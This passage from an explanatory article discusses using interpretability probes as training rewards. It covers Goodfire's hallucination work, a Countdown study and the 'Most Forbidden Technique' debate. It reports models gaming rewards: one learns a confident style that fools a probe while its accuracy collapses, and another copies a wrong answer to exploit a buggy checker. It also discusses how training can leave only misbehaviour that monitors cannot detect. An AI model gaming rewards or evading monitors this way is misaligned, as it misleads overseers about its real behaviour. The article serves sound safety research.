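Inserted replies derailed about 3% of answers. In one, a user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. The student corrected a detail of the case, then said it had never heard of the case. It spent the rest of the answer discussing the case and retracting its statements. Prasad and colleagues had not trained the student to continue from text containing its own corrections, and they expect such training, along with a stronger model, to solve the problem.

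McGrath says in The Cognitive Revolution that the student's text became nonsensical if training went on too long, so the researchers stopped before they saw any sign of the probes failing. The result therefore covers only one behaviour and one amount of training, and the paper notes that further optimisation might change it.

### One grader for the labels and the results

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the probes' training data and also graded the final system. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of invented legal citation, the probes learn to accept it, the student earns rewards for it, and the evaluation counts it as an improvement. The 58% figure therefore partly measures how well the student learned to agree with Gemini.

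Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples by hand and repeated the web searches, but they give no error rate. McGrath argues that the student could hardly have learned to fool Gemini, because it would need to predict what a stronger model with web search would find. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about deliberate evasion, but it doesn't rule out ordinary errors shared by the labels and the evaluation. A different grader or a large sample checked by people would be a better test for those errors.

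The test questions also came from the same collection as the training questions. A student trained this way might do worse on unfamiliar subjects, or in long conversations where a user keeps adding new claims.

### A probe that made a model worse

A Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), had a very different result. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer, so they could see exactly when the probe was wrong.

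They first trained the model in the ordinary way, with the program's verdict as the reward. A linear probe applied at the end of the model's reasoning could then predict whether its answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.98 on new puzzles. Picking the attempt with the highest probe score out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained the model further with the probe's score as the only reward. Over 100 steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. Accuracy had hardly changed after 20 steps, so a short trial would not have revealed the drop.

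The probe had partly learned to recognise a style of writing, because correct answers in its training data tended to come with orderly, step-by-step explanations. In a second run, which began from an earlier version of the model, every response had at least three stock features of that style, compared with 15% of responses after ordinary training. The model still wrote confident explanations but got the arithmetic wrong, and the accuracy of its first answer fell from 29% to 7%.

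Yeung and Ramaswamy also ran the probe on a separate copy of the model, but they replaced that copy with the latest version every round, while Goodfire kept its copy fixed. This difference may matter, but a fixed copy would not necessarily have prevented the failure, because the model had changed the text it wrote and a fixed copy would have processed the same orderly explanations.

Other differences could explain why Goodfire's student did better. It was 24 times larger, a separate judge screened its replies, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model had 20 times the weight. Its correction probe was also trained on more than 370,000 failed corrections, which may have made style a less useful clue. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so we don't know which one a developer most needs to copy.

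Yeung and Ramaswamy had more success when the probe had less influence. In one version, they multiplied the probe's score by the program's score, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, however high the probe scored it. In another, the model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and learned only from the four that the probe ranked highest, with the program still supplying the reward. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1% in the first version and 59.8% in the second, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. These gains could be due to chance, but neither version collapsed.

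Both versions need a program that can check every answer. That makes them hard to apply to hallucinations, where the probe was used to avoid the work of checking answers.

The project also tested whether training had changed the role of the probe's direction. Before the probe became the reward, steering along this direction had no clear effect. Afterwards, at one of three strengths, it raised accuracy 8 points above steering in a random direction. Yeung and Ramaswamy see this as a sign that training had made the model start using the direction, which would be the opposite of what happened in the refusal experiments, where the steering vectors weakened. But they tested only 97 puzzles, so the 8-point difference could easily be chance.

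Probes may add little if a developer can already see the cheating. In a small experiment from July 2026, a model of the same size learned to exploit a planted bug in an arithmetic checker by copying a wrong answer from its prompt. A probe detected the copying almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998), but so did simply comparing the answer with the prompt. When the checker also required some working, the model never learned to fake the working and got better at arithmetic instead. A probe would be more useful for misconduct that isn't visible in the text, but the experiment produced no misconduct of that kind to test it on.

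### Should developers train on interpretability at all?

Some AI safety writers think developers should never use a feature as a reward, even if it works in a particular case. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad ones that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the Most Forbidden Technique". He would train a model only on its outputs and keep interpretability tools for finding out what it is really doing.

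Suppose a company has only one good test for deception and trains a model to pass it. If the model then passes, either it has become more honest or the test has stopped working, and the company has no other test it can use to find out which.

Goodfire replies that much depends on how the training uses the tool. McGrath's main principle is that developers should not fight gradient descent, the process that adjusts a model's weights to fit its training. In the earlier example of a text that does arithmetic in a pirate's voice, a developer might try to delete the pirate direction from every update. The data would still reward talking like a pirate, so the model would learn to represent it another way. McGrath prefers methods, such as inoculation prompting, that change what the training rewards so that it no longer pushes the model to learn the pirate voice.

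The hallucination experiment follows the same principle. The student learns through ordinary reinforcement learning, and the probes affect it only by scoring its text. McGrath reports that in this case changing its behaviour was easier for the student than evading the probes.

Critics answer that the training pressure then moves to whatever the developer doesn't understand. Interpretability tools explain only part of what happens inside a model. SAEs, for instance, leave out some of every activation, and a probe captures one direction out of thousands. If training removes the versions of a behaviour that the tools can detect, only versions they can't detect will remain. A developer may not notice, because every available tool would show an improvement.

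Because of this concern, Goodfire proposes keeping some tools out of training. Tools used in training, such as probes and SAEs, must take little compute because they have to run on every example. A final test happens only once, so it can use much slower tools. McGrath suggests AI agents that investigate a model at length, and models that answer questions about another model's activations. Natural language autoencoders, which are too slow for live traffic, would also work for this test.

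Using separate tools for training and testing helps only to the extent that the tools differ. McGrath concedes in a footnote that the most successful methods so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts. If training led a model to represent something in a way that broke this assumption, both sets of tools could fail at once. He is more hopeful about tools that can express a wider range of patterns. The proposal is still hypothetical, and Goodfire says it would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a frontier model.

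On The Cognitive Revolution podcast, McGrath says he would not use these methods on a frontier model at the current level of understanding, because other companies plan to rely on interpretability for their final checks. He would first want to see results from auditing games, in which investigators look for a flaw that somebody has planted in a model. The investigators would have to do at least as well on models trained this way as on others. Balsam advises against using the methods to make a model less deceptive, and says there may be some behaviours for which nobody should ever use them. Reducing hallucinations is a safer place to start because researchers can check the facts.

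### Byrnes's conditional defence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about the straightforward way of training language models on interpretability. But he thinks a different design might avoid the problem, and he gives the human brain as an example.

People feel bad when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. In Byrnes's account, the brain's reward system must therefore use some input from the person's beliefs. This is a kind of training on interpretability, but the bad feeling doesn't usually make people stop understanding that their friend is in pain.

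Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong, and desires change in response to reward. The reward system reads the beliefs, but reward doesn't directly change them, so it doesn't push them into a form the system can no longer read. A language model has no such separation, because a reward can change any of its weights.

Byrnes added a correction on 13 February 2026, saying that reward can still strengthen a plan that avoids the detector if the plan comes up by chance or a partial version of it earns some reward. The design only removes the direct pressure to create such plans. He also notes that human sympathy is not very reliable, since people find ways to avoid situations and thoughts that would make them feel bad. He calls the approach "not-obviously-doomed" and recommends more research, but doesn't claim that it would make a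 powerful AI safe.

Goodfire's frozen copy meets part of Byrnes's condition. During training, the probe reads only the frozen copy, which the reward never changes, so the reward can't make that copy harder to read. But the reward does change the student, and a monitor used after training has to read the student. The correction applies here too, because the student can happen to produce text that the frozen copy scores too highly and then learn to produce more of it.

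One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested gradient routing, which limits the weights that a given part of training can change. A developer could let the probe's reward change only the weights responsible for desires. As the commenter says, nobody knows whether a language model has such weights, or whether a developer could create them without making the model less capable.

### Evaluating the earlier version

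*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise. Developers could train a model on interpretability, but they would run their safety evaluations on the version from before that training and trust the new version no more than the old one. They would also publish the old version so that outsiders could examine it. Interpretability tools would then still work on the model that developers and outsiders test.

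The proposal also forbids further training for capabilities during or after the training on interpretability, since the model might relearn the bad behaviour in a form that is harder to detect. This rule would be hard to follow for a company that updates its models every few months. For each release, it would have to go back to the version from before the training on interpretability, add the new capabilities, evaluate the result, and then repeat that training.
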